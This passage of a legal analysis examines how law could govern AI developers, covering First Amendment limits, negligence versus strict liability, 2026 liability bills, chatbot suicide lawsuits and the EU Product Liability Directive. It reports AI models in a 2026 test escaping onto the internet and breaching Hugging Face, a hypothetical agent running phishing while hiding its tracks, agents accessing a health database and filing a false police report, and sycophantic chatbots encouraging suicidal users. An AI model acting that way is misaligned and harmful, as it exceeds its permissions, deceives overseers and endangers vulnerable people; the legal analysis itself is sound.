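A second California law bars platforms from showing minors "addictive feeds", which are based on their past behaviour, unless a parent consents. The ruling on this law is more relevant to AI. *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Judge Edward Davila refused to block it on 5 August 2026. Davila accepted that a platform expresses a value judgment when it removes posts about self-harm, but he found that a feed that predicts what will keep someone scrolling is "merely a mirror" of that person's interests. For example, a platform shows cat videos because its algorithm predicts that the user will watch them, regardless of its managers' views on cats.

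By analogy, a state could probably stop a company from using a teenager's past conversations to make a chatbot harder to leave. It would have a harder time dictating which subjects the chatbot must refuse, because refusals resemble content moderation. The analogy is imperfect because a chatbot composes its own sentences, whereas a feed ranks other people's posts. Courts have not settled whether those sentences are protected speech, and developers also raise that question when people sue them over chatbots.

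| Rule for a chatbot | Likely treatment under the First Amendment |
|---|---|
| Keep activity logs, or be able to stop the model | Little difficulty, because the rule concerns operation |
| Turn off long-term memory for minors by default | Probably acceptable, like California's privacy defaults |
| Tell users they are talking to software | Compelled speech, but courts are more lenient about short factual disclosures |
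| Refuse to discuss a listed subject | Strict scrutiny, unless the content is unprotected, such as child sexual abuse material |
| Avoid anything "materially detrimental" to a child | Probably too vague, whatever the subject |

Disclosure rules are more open to legal challenge than they may look. Law360's *NetChoice Seeks To Halt Calif. Social Media Warning Law* reports that NetChoice, a trade association, is challenging California's mandatory mental health warnings on social media, arguing that the state may not make a company its "mouthpiece". A notice that a chatbot is software should be easier to defend than a warning about its effects on mental health, because hardly anyone disputes that it is software.

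A developer might also cite the 2024 ruling to challenge management-based rules such as California's SB 53, because these rules also require firms to write about risk. This argument looks fairly weak, since a developer can write a plan for catastrophic risk without deciding which lawful speech is harmful to children.

### Writing AI duties broadly or narrowly

Narrow rules have worked better where legislators already know which design choice is the problem. Rules on default settings are the clearest example, because engineers can follow them and regulators can check compliance before anyone complains. An AI law could similarly deny an agent access to a user's email, contacts or payment accounts until the user grants it. This would not have stopped OpenAI's models in July, because they used exposed logins, but it would limit a lot of ordinary damage.

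A broad duty is still useful for flaws that nobody predicted. No legislator would have thought to prohibit a video uploader that created keys to other people's accounts, yet Article 25 covered it. But if regulators wait for a breach before applying the duty, they judge the design in hindsight, as a negligence court does, but without compensating anyone. To prevent harm, a broad AI duty would need a regulator that examined some designs before release and published which ones it accepted or rejected, so that other developers could learn from them.

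American legislators have less room for broad wording, especially when a rule might affect what a chatbot says. They can reduce the legal risk by regulating specific functions, such as memory, spending limits and access to accounts, and by naming the injury they want to prevent. Open-ended standards such as "reasonable care" may work better when applied after harm, because a judge then knows what happened to a particular person.

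## Negligence and strict liability for AI developers

Under negligence law, courts already decide after harm occurs whether the defendant took reasonable care. The Trump administration wants to rely on such existing law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, argue that it would be more effective than new rules, as Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*. Legal scholars disagree about whether negligence is enough for AI. The main alternative is strict liability, which would make developers liable for harm even if they had been careful.

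### What a claimant has to prove

Someone who sues in negligence has to show that four things are more likely than not:

1. The defendant owed the claimant a duty to take reasonable care.
2. The defendant breached that duty by taking less care than a reasonable person would have.
3. The breach caused the harm.
4. The claimant suffered damage of a kind the law compensates.

If Hugging Face sued OpenAI over the July 2026 breach, duty could be a problem, because negligence law mainly protects against physical injury and property damage and often does not compensate purely financial losses. To show a breach of duty, Hugging Face would have to name something OpenAI should have done, such as monitoring the models closely enough to notice that they were on the open internet. It would then have to show that better monitoring would have caught them before they reached its systems, where they did real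 but modest damage.

Breach is often the hardest part to prove because the developer has most of the evidence. A claimant can demand the developer's documents, so the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, overstates the difficulty when it calls this "an impossible burden" in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026). But the claimant also needs an expert who can explain which change in training or monitoring would have prevented the harm, and sometimes nobody knows.

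### The Hand formula

The best-known test for breach comes from a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while its attendant was away. Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the owner should have kept someone on board. Under his test, omitting a precaution is negligent if its burden (B) is less than the probability of the accident (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L).

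Suppose a model has a 3% chance of causing a $500 million loss, and a $2 million monitoring system would cut the chance to 2%. The system would prevent $5 million of expected loss (1% of $500 million), so a developer that leaves it out is negligent. A second system would cost $4 million and cut the chance from 2% to 1.5%, preventing only $2.5 million of expected loss. A developer can leave that one out and still have taken reasonable care.

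Spending $2 million to avoid a $500 million loss is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of the loss by more than 0.4 percentage points. A court could therefore decide this case without knowing the exact probability, as long as it could tell whether the reduction exceeds that threshold. Even that may be difficult for a new kind of accident, because experts disagree enormously about the probability of some AI harms.

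The burden of a precaution, B, also includes what users lose. If the monitoring system blocks legitimate security research, for example, the value of that research belongs in B. Courts seldom calculate B explicitly. They more often ask what other careful firms do, which works better for barges than for AI because AI developers are still working out what precautions they should take.

### Care levels and activity levels

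The developer that installs the first monitoring system but not the second has been careful, yet its model still has a 2% chance of causing the loss, an expected cost to other people of $10 million. The victims bear that cost under negligence, and the developer bears it under strict liability.

Strict liability would not change the developer's decision about either system. The developer would still install the first and skip the second, which costs $4 million and would save only $2.5 million in expected damages. If courts apply the Hand formula accurately, negligence and strict liability lead to the same level of care.

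Negligence and strict liability differ in their effect on the level of activity, meaning how much of the risky thing a firm does, if any. Suppose the developer expects to earn $6 million from the model after paying for the first system. Under negligence it will release the model and keep the $6 million, although the release costs other people $10 million on average. Under strict liability it would expect to lose $4 million, so it has a reason not to release the model.

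An AI company's level of activity includes how many customers get access to a model, how many agents run unattended, and how often staff test dangerous capabilities with the usual refusals relaxed, as OpenAI did in July. A court hearing a negligence case is more likely to examine how carefully the company ran a test than whether it should have run so many tests.

### When the law already imposes strict liability

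American courts impose strict liability for "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as blasting with dynamite. Under the *Third Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of the law written for judges, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it is not in common use and creates a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care.

Frontier AI may not meet either condition. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, but only a few companies train frontier models, so whether the activity is in common use depends on how a court describes it. The requirement that everyone be taking reasonable care is a bigger obstacle in cases of misuse, because a terrorist who uses a model to design a weapon is not taking reasonable care. The *Restatement*'s test therefore fits a model that does damage by itself much better than a model that someone misuses. The test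 also refers to physical harm, so it would probably exclude the theft of data from Hugging Face.

Vicarious liability is another kind of strict liability, in which one party pays for a wrong that another commits. If a delivery company's driver runs a red light and hits a cyclist, the cyclist can sue the company even if it hired, trained and supervised the driver well. A court could treat an AI agent like the driver and make a company pay for what its agent does.

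Applying employer liability to AI is attractive for agents that behave like employees, but it raises two problems. First, an employer is liable only if the employee did something wrong, and the law has no settled way to decide whether software was careless. An agent might make far fewer mistakes than a human bookkeeper but occasionally make one that no human would, and a court would have to decide whether to compare it with a careful person or with other software. Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, calls this a "baseline problem" in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*. The second problem is deciding who the employer is, since the developer trained the agent but the user gave it the job. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security told Eastland that it remains unsettled whether users share responsibility for what they instruct models to do.

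A 2025 Rhode Island bill, SB 358, tried to solve both problems. A claimant who was not a user would have to prove that the AI system's conduct would have been a tort if a human had done it. The developer would then be liable, unless the user or a company that had modified the system intended the conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it. For torts that require a state of mind, such as an intention to deceive, the court would presume that the system had the state of mind the court would infer from similar human conduct. The developer could try to rebut this presumption.

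### Weil's case for strict liability

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, helped design the Rhode Island bill. Weil has been arguing with Ramakrishnan since 2024, when van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung described tort law as mainly a way to fill gaps until regulation arrived. Weil replied in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024). Across several articles, the case for strict liability has five premises:

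1. Developers and their customers get most of the benefit of more capable AI, while other people bear most of the risk.
2. Negligence law makes developers pay for only part of that risk, because courts ask a narrow question about breach.
3. A developer that follows the best available safety practices may still leave a large risk.
4. Developers know better than regulators or judges how to reduce the risk, and when not to release a model.
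5. A developer that must pay for all the harm it causes will use this knowledge, and will still release models whose benefits exceed their risks.

Weil's point in *The limits of liability* (2024) about who bears the risk is fairly easy to accept in the case of bystanders, who have no dealings with the developer.

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil shows how narrow the breach question is with the example of an SUV driver who hits a pedestrian. The court asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, not whether the trip was worth the risk or the driver needed such a heavy vehicle. Weil expects courts to treat AI the same way. If OpenAI ran all the standard tests before releasing a model and a criminal then bypassed its safeguards to run a huge internet scam, OpenAI would probably not be liable, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were unlikely to hold.

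This is a prediction about how judges will behave, and it doesn't follow from the Hand formula. Delaying a release is also a precaution, and a court could weigh the burden of delay against the harm it would prevent. That would bring the court close to deciding whether the developer should have released the model at all. Judges have avoided asking whether drivers should have been driving at all, and they may be even more reluctant to second-guess the release of a product that millions of people like.

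Anthropic, in a 2024 letter about California's SB 1047, described AI safety as a new field in which best practices were still a subject of original research, which supports Weil's premise about safety practices. If so, a developer that follows current best practices has done what it reasonably can, but its model may still be unsafe. It might be more responsible to wait for better methods, but negligence law gives the developer little reason to do so.

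Weil also argues that strict liability works when people disagree about the risk. A legislature must judge how dangerous AI is before it writes a rule. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) explains that under strict liability, a developer that is right to think its model is safe will pay little. But a developer that is wrongly confident will also expect to pay little, and will discover its mistake only after someone is harmed. The argument also assumes that the developer can pay, which it could not after a large enough catastrophe. Weil would therefore add punitive damages for near misses.

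Weil acknowledges that even strict liability would not cover some harms. Nobody could sue over AI interference in an election, for instance. If a company published research that led its rivals to rush out careless products, people injured by those products could not realistically sue the company that published the research.

### Ramakrishnan's defence of negligence

Ramakrishnan offers a "qualified defense" of negligence as the main form of tort liability for developers. He objects to strict liability partly because developers cannot capture all the benefits of their models. Anthropic said in April 2026 that one of its models had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities in operating systems and web browsers. Fixing a browser protects everyone who uses it, including people who have never paid Anthropic.

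The earlier model, which earns its developer $6 million and leaves $10 million of expected harm, might also bring $7 million of benefits to people who pay nothing for it. Its total benefits would then be $13 million, more than the expected harm, but under strict liability the developer would still expect to lose $4 million and so have a reason to withhold it. Negligence would let the release go ahead. The strict liability result contradicts Weil's premise that developers will release every model whose benefits exceed its risks, because developers consider their own revenue and not the total benefits.

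The objection is good, but it supports negligence less than it might seem. Sparing careful developers the remaining $10 million works like a subsidy. They receive it whether their models bring outsiders $7 million of benefits or none, and it is largest for the models with the most remaining risk. A supporter of strict liability could reply that governments should pay for the outside benefits directly, for example by rewarding companies that find and fix vulnerabilities. That would be more precise in theory, but governments may not do it.

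Ramakrishnan connects this objection with misuse by third parties. Some users of a general-purpose model will be criminals, and under strict liability the developer might have to pay for the harm they do with it, however good its safeguards were. Under a similar rule, email providers and locksmiths could be liable for their customers' crimes. Under negligence, the developer's liability depends on whether its safeguards were reasonable, which seems fairer when someone else chose to commit the crime.

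Weil answers that AI developers have more control over misuse than makers of most dangerous tools. Nobody can build a gun that works for home defence but not for murder, whereas a developer can train a model to help with chemistry homework and refuse to help with nerve agents. This argument holds in the clearest cases but is weaker for cybersecurity, where the same search for vulnerabilities can serve an attacker or a defender. A reasonable compromise would be to apply strict liability when a model does something harmful that nobody told it to do, and negligence when a person misuses it.

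Ramakrishnan also values negligence because it is general. Product liability, which many scholars have favoured for AI, may not cover models that a company uses only internally or shares privately, or weights that it publishes. Negligence applies to conduct, so it can cover a careless internal test like the one in July. This argument is strong against relying on product liability but weak against Weil's proposal, because a rule for abnormally dangerous activities could treat training or testing a frontier model as the activity, whether or not anyone sells the model.

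### The malfunction doctrine

Ramakrishnan does not think negligence law is adequate as it stands, and proposes that judges change it. They would extend the duty of care to economic and emotional injury when a model behaves much like a serious human wrongdoer, and adopt a "malfunction doctrine" similar to the one in product liability.

The existing doctrine helps claimants when a product fails in a way that products of its kind normally don't. If a new car catches fire while parked in a garage, its owner doesn't have to identify the faulty wire before a jury can hear the case. Ramakrishnan would apply the same doctrine to a model that does something closely resembling a crime or an intentional tort, or that clearly falls short of the safety people are entitled to expect. The claimant could take the case to a jury without further evidence that the developer had been careless.

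Weil's example shows how much this would change. A user tells an agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent decides that the easiest way is to send phishing emails and steal people's identities. It covers its tracks, so the user cannot know. Under current law, the victims would have to name a specific precaution that the developer should have taken, which might be impossible. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports Weil's warning that an agent could do something criminal by human standards without anyone being liable under current law.

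With both of Ramakrishnan's changes, the victims could sue for their financial losses and reach a jury by proving what the agent did. The developer could still present evidence of its training and testing, and the jury could find that it had been careful. Under the Rhode Island bill, that evidence would make no difference. The two scholars are therefore closer on rogue agents than their general positions suggest. They mainly disagree about whether a careful developer should be liable when its agent does wrong.

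The malfunction doctrine could sometimes work much like strict liability, because juries will not always sympathize with a developer that says it did everything right when its agent robbed people. The doctrine would be less predictable than strict liability, though, and a developer might spend more on lawyers and experts than it would have paid the victims.

Ramakrishnan adds that no liability rule would be enough, partly because the threat of lawsuits can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks. He calls for rules that apply before harm occurs, enforced by government or neutral outside experts.

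### The case for less liability

Some writers want to limit both kinds of liability. Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, argues in AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) that it is too early to use tort law as the main way of governing AI. Social norms about AI are still forming, so "reasonable care" has little settled meaning, and judges without technical expertise could shape the industry by accident. Frazier also worries about the more than 1,000 AI bills then under consideration, most of them in state legislatures. A large laboratory can pay a compliance team to follow dozens of state laws, but a small one may not be able to. He prefers a single federal approach.

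Weil replies that uncertainty is a reason to prefer liability, since regulators face the same uncertainty and have to act earlier. Weil also thinks variation between states matters less for strict liability than for other rules, because a developer has to do the same thing in every state, which is to avoid causing harm. That answers much of Frazier's objection to strict liability, but not his objection to negligence, because juries in two states could still reach opposite conclusions about the same safeguard.

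Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the White House in 2025, worries more about innovation. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, he observes that successful American technologies such as Covid vaccines, SpaceX launches, mobile phone towers and social media have often had some protection from lawsuits. Software has long been protected in practice too, because developers disclaim liability in contracts that users must accept. Ball expects this protection to weaken for AI whether or not legislators act, since judges built much of American strict liability without them. He also fears that a modest liability rule would expand over time, as earlier ones did.

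The examples are less helpful to AI companies than they look. US law requires launch companies to insure against injuries to the public, and a federal programme offers modest compensation to people injured by Covid vaccines. In both cases, Congress limited liability but left injured people a possible source of payment.

Ball suggests that AI systems could negotiate a contract for each commercial use of an agent. A florist would get generous terms and a hospital stricter ones, and in return the developer would be immune from tort claims. This could work well between a developer and its business customers. The contracts could also include promises to bystanders, but bystanders would not help negotiate them and would lose the right to sue. Ball accepts that the scheme probably could not handle catastrophes by itself.

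Ball, however, wants to keep tort liability for AI. Ball (2025) drafted a statute, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, to "clarify and reinforce the common law". It also includes transparency rules and a three-year "national learning period" to avoid a patchwork of AI regulations.

### Three proposals from 2026

Three proposals published between July and October 2026 would make developers liable in different ways. The Future of Life Institute wrote a model bill for legislators to adopt or adapt. Senators Hawley and Murphy proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act, and Representative Lori Trahan proposed the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act.

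| | Future of Life Institute's model bill | AI Agent Accountability Act | CLAIM Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may sue | Victims, including in class actions, and attorneys general | Federal and state attorneys general, and probably some victims | People harmed, including third parties |
| Whom | Developers of frontier models | Developers and operators of AI agents | Developers |
| For what harm | Catastrophic harm | Hacking | Harm their AI agents cause |
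| On what proof | The model caused the harm | For developers, a lack of reasonable safeguards, and that they knew or should have known the agent could hack | The agent caused the harm; reasonable care is no defence |
| Status | Template, July 2026 | Announced 1 October 2026 | Discussion draft, 7 October 2026 |

Under a Future of Life Institute proposal, frontier AI developers would be strictly liable for catastrophic harm, so victims would not have to prove negligence or a defect. The Institute defines catastrophic harm as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure, from one event or over any 12 months. If several frontier developers contributed to a model, a victim could recover the full amount from any of them. A developer that published its weights would remain strictly liable for five years for any reasonably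 foreseeable catastrophe involving the model or a modified version of it. Deployers, users and universities would be exempt, and a developer could not use a contract to pass the cost on to them.

This is close to Weil's position, but only for disasters. Victims of harm below the bill's threshold would still have to rely on existing law. The bill also covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models were trained with fewer. A company could therefore cause a catastrophe with a very capable model and owe nothing under the bill because it had trained the model efficiently. The compute limit seems unnecessary in a liability law. Regulators enforcing a reporting law need some way to identify dangerous models in advance, but after a model has caused 100 deaths, they don't need its training compute to judge whether it was dangerous.

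The Hawley–Murphy bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026). The bill would require developers to use reasonable safeguards, which is essentially a negligence standard. Operators, the people or companies running an agent, would be liable if they knew the agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. The Act already allows some victims to sue, so they could probably sue under the new provisions too.

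Unlike ordinary negligence law, the bill also carries criminal penalties, and Murphy has said that executives could go to prison. Criminal punishment because a developer "should have known" something is unusually severe, since serious crimes normally require intent or at least recklessness. Before announcing the bill, Hawley said it would target "reckless design", according to Roll Call. A recklessness standard for the criminal penalties and a negligence standard for damages would fit better with the rest of the law.

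Stanciuc reports that Trahan's draft would hold developers responsible even if they had taken reasonable care. The draft appears to go furthest towards strict liability, because it is not limited to hacking and does not seem to require a catastrophe.

Each proposal would treat the July breach differently. The model bill would not cover it because the breach was far too small. Under the Hawley–Murphy bill, OpenAI could hardly deny knowing that its models might hack, since it was testing exactly that. The dispute would be over whether its isolated environment and monitoring were reasonable. Under the CLAIM Act, Hugging Face would probably need to show only that OpenAI's agents had caused its losses. If a terrorist used a chatbot's advice to build a biological weapon, the model bill would be the most useful of the three. The Hawley–Murphy bill would not apply, and the CLAIM Act might not either,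 because the harm would come from a person, not an agent.

None of this is law yet. Graham reported that Hawley and Murphy had introduced their bill, but Hawley's own release described them only as announcing it. Trahan's release called the CLAIM Act a discussion draft, which a member circulates for comment before introducing a bill. Targeted News Service carried both releases. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will lapse unless a member reintroduces it.

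## When courts judge the design: defect claims and injunctions

The three liability proposals from 2026 are not yet law, but product liability law already makes manufacturers pay for injuries caused by defective products. Families have sued chatbot companies under it since 2024, mostly alleging design defects, which are flaws in a product's plan rather than in one unit. A jury that finds a chatbot's design defective has usually accepted that the company should have built it differently. Liability can therefore prescribe design too, but only for one product at a time and after someone has been hurt.

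### Two tests for a defective design

Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product is more dangerous than an ordinary user would expect in foreseeable use. The claimant doesn't need to know how to build a better product. If a stepladder collapses under a person of normal weight, jurors can decide from experience that it should not have.

The second test is whether the maker could have reduced the risk with a reasonable alternative design. The *Third Restatement* adopts this test for most products and requires the claimant to show that leaving out the alternative made the product "not reasonably safe". The court weighs the expense of the alternative and any lost usefulness against the injuries it would prevent. This is close to the Hand formula in negligence, except that the jury examines the product more than the company's conduct.

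States differ on which test to use. Florida's supreme court refused in 2015 to make claimants prove an alternative design. California allows either test, but reserves the consumer expectations test for products whose minimum safety ordinary people can judge from everyday experience. Under California's version of the second test, once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. This helps claimants considerably, and many of the cases against OpenAI are in California.

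### Raine v. OpenAI and the safer chatbot

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. According to ThePrint, they allege that the chatbot gave him information about suicide methods and offered to help write a suicide note. They also object to design features including a memory that carried over between conversations and human-like cues that encouraged attachment, according to a law firm's summary, *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death and Product Liability Claims Over Teen’s ChatGPT Use*.

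According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), the family's strict liability claim is worded in terms of consumer expectations. Jurors would hardly need an expert to decide that a chatbot should not encourage a suicidal teenager. But a judge might find the way training and safety filters produce a reply too technical for a consumer expectations test, and the family would then need to argue about alternative designs.

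The family's best alternative design uses technology OpenAI already had. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports the family's allegation that OpenAI blocked requests for copyrighted material but chose not to block conversations about self-harm. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's monitoring software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm. A safer design could have acted on those flags by refusing to continue the discussion, giving crisis contacts and, for a minor, alerting a parent.

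OpenAI announced parental controls and distress alerts after the family in *Raine* sued, which suggests such features were feasible. Federal courts do not admit a later improvement to prove that the earlier design was defective, but they may admit it to show feasibility if the maker disputes that. California does not apply its version of this rule to strict liability claims, so the jury could probably hear about the new controls.

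The alternative would also make the chatbot less useful to some people. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its users in a given week, or 1,500 in every million, have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Suppose a filter catches 90% of these users and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. For every million users, it would correctly flag 1,350 and wrongly flag 9,985, so roughly seven out of eight people it interrupted would be novelists, nurses, grieving relatives and others who were not in danger.

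How much false alarms matter depends on what the chatbot does after a flag. A message with a helpline number delays a novelist by a few seconds. Ending the conversation is more disruptive, and could hurt a person at risk who has nobody else to talk to. The claimant would therefore do best to propose an escalating response, with a helpline number after the first flag and firmer steps after many flags over several days. Requiring repeated flags for the firmer steps would produce far fewer false alarms, and the filter would still have caught a user who was flagged hundreds of times.

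The family also has to show that the alternative design would probably have prevented the death. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused it, and argues that Adam already had significant risk factors and that the chatbot encouraged him to seek help more than 100 times, according to *Can a Company Be Liable for Wrongful Death*. Those referrals help OpenAI show that it gave warnings, but they also suggest that the software detected the danger and continued the conversation. The family's alternative would have to do more than repeat the same advice. OpenAI also argued that Adam had violated its terms of use. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had done so "by engaging with ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act".

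No single expert could testify to all this. An engineer who has built safety filters could explain what was feasible and how often the filter would be wrong. A psychiatrist or suicide-prevention researcher could assess whether an interruption was likely to help. OpenAI's own staff could say which safeguards the company had considered and rejected. The most persuasive evidence might come from an engineer replaying the recorded conversations through the original model, with and without the proposed safeguard. The engineer would need that model, the filters and the logs, all of which OpenAI controls. The replay still could not show how Adam would have responded to a different answer.

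In February 2026, a California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, according to the National Law Review. The order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists *Raine* among them. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT's "sycophantic design", its tendency to agree with and flatter users, reinforced delusions and suicidal thoughts.

Even when cases are coordinated, courts may reach different conclusions about the same design. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) describes a state case about whether ChatGPT contributed to Stein-Erik Soelberg killing his mother, and a federal case about whether it contributed to his suicide. In April, the federal judge refused to pause the federal case until the state case was over. One court could accept a safeguard that the other finds inadequate, and OpenAI would then have to meet the stricter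 court's standard.

### Whether a chatbot is a product, and its output speech

Both questions came up in the case of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida who became attached to a *Game of Thrones* character on the Character.AI app and died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of the claims proceed. At that stage a judge has to assume the claimant's allegations are true.

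Character Technologies argued that its app was a service. Courts also generally refuse to treat ideas and words as products, so a reader injured by following a book usually can't bring a product claim against its publisher. Conway held that the app was a product as far as Garcia's claims concerned defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". Garcia alleged that, among other defects, the app failed to check users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and gave its characters human mannerisms such as stuttering.

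This distinction works well for an age check, which a company can add without changing what the chatbot says. It works less well for the mannerisms, such as stuttering, because they are part of the chatbot's text. It is even harder to apply to sycophancy, because a developer can make a model less flattering only by changing what it says. A court would have to decide whether flattery is a feature of the software or an idea that it expresses.

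The company also argued that the First Amendment protected its users' right to receive the chatbot's output. Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, but she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. The company had compared its characters with video games and social media without explaining why words strung together by a language model express anything. Conway drew on a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a platform still makes an expressive choice when it leaves the decision to an AI tool.

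FIRE, a free-speech group, calls this analysis "cursory" on its case page, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, and AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) argues that the judge got it wrong. The critics have a point, since people read chatbot replies for the ideas in them, whoever or whatever wrote them. But Conway left the question open, and a company with a fuller argument could win on it later.

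The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed either ruling, and neither binds another judge. Goldman had warned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins like this one might give plaintiffs false hope. Character.AI had already stopped allowing under-18s to hold open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025, although no court had ordered it to.

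The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would settle the product question nationwide by defining AI systems as products. Developers would be liable for defective designs, inadequate warnings, broken express promises and unreasonably dangerous systems. A deployer would be liable if it substantially modified a system or deliberately misused it. The act would also restrict contract terms that waive these rights, and let states keep stronger protections. The bill could not settle the speech question, because a statute cannot override the First Amendment. It too will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first.

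### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software as a product, including AI that people use over the internet. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity is exempt. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, but a substantial modification, which can be a software update, may count as placing a new product on the market.

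Liability is strict, and a company cannot exclude it by contract. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. This resembles the consumer expectations test, and the claimant does not have to propose an alternative design. Courts consider the product's foreseeable use, the needs of its intended users, and the effect of any ability it has to learn after release.

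The new rules on evidence may help claimants more than the definition of a defect does:

- If the claimant presents a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets.
- If the company fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. It does the same if the product obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use, much like the malfunction doctrine in US law, or broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage.
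- If the product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant can show that a defect, a causal link or both are likely, and the court then presumes them.

The company can rebut any of these presumptions. The one about technical complexity should matter most for AI, because often nobody can trace a harmful reply to a particular decision in training. It adds little in Ireland, where a civil claimant only has to prove that something is more likely than not, but it should help much more in countries such as Germany, where judges normally have to be convinced that a fact is true.

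A company also has several defences. It can show that the defect probably did not exist when it released the product, but this defence fails if the defect came from its own later updates or from its failure to supply a necessary security update. It can show that the defect resulted from following a legal requirement. Unless the member state has removed this defence, it can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. This last defence could leave a large gap in liability for frontier models, which regularly do things that nobody predicted, but it should not protect a developer against a known tendency such as sycophancy. A court can also reduce compensation if the injured person was partly at fault.

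Under the directive, only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used solely for work, and loss or corruption of data not used for work at all. Hugging Face could not have used it, and neither could an applicant wrongly rejected by a hiring tool. Information also doesn't count as a product. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours when the author meant minutes. A reader who suffered a skin reaction could not bring a product claim, because the fault was in the advice, not the newspaper itself. A chatbot that gave the same advice would fall between software, which the directive covers, and information, which it doesn't, so European courts will have to draw much the same line as Judge Conway.

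In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have helped some of the people the first one leaves out. In claims based on fault, it would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume a link between a company's fault and what its system did. In February 2025 the Commission said it would withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" between the Parliament and the member states, and would consider whether to try another approach. Axel Voss, who led the Parliament's work on the proposal, suspected pressure from industry lobbyists. The rejected job applicant must rely on discrimination law and whatever help with evidence national courts provide.

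### Asking a court to act before the harm

Claims for damages require an injury, but a court can also issue an injunction, an order to do or stop doing something, to prevent threatened harm. On 12 November 2026, the consumer group Public Citizen and three other nonprofits asked a San Francisco court for an injunction against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. They want the judge to bar the companies from developing or deploying systems more capable than their best ones on that date, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). The nonprofits also want to stop AI systems from conducting or directing research into more capable ones on their own. If the nonprofits won, the court would impose a capability limit much broader than anything Congress or California has enacted.

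The nonprofits are suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private parties ask a court to stop unlawful business practices but does not provide damages. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the nonprofits call unlawful in their complaint, from self-improving AI to the deployment of systems that hack other people's computers. The nonprofits also argue that these practices are a public nuisance, a claim that states have long used against pollution.

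To sue under this law, private plaintiffs must have lost money or property. The nonprofits claim they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). California's supreme court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so the requirement may be a smaller obstacle than it would be in federal court.

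The plaintiffs will have a harder time connecting their evidence to the order they want. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) describes AI agents gaining access to an Australian government healthcare database and sending a false report to Philadelphia police. These incidents are good evidence that the companies do not fully control their agents, but much weaker evidence that the next model will cause a catastrophe. The complaint's case for catastrophe relies heavily on the companies' own warnings, such as Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". Courts normally want threatened harm to be likely and fairly close, and an executive's broad forecast may not be enough to show that.

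The nonprofits have a better argument that damages would be inadequate, which is usually a condition for an injunction. Their complaint cites a warning in Anthropic's stock-offering documents that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

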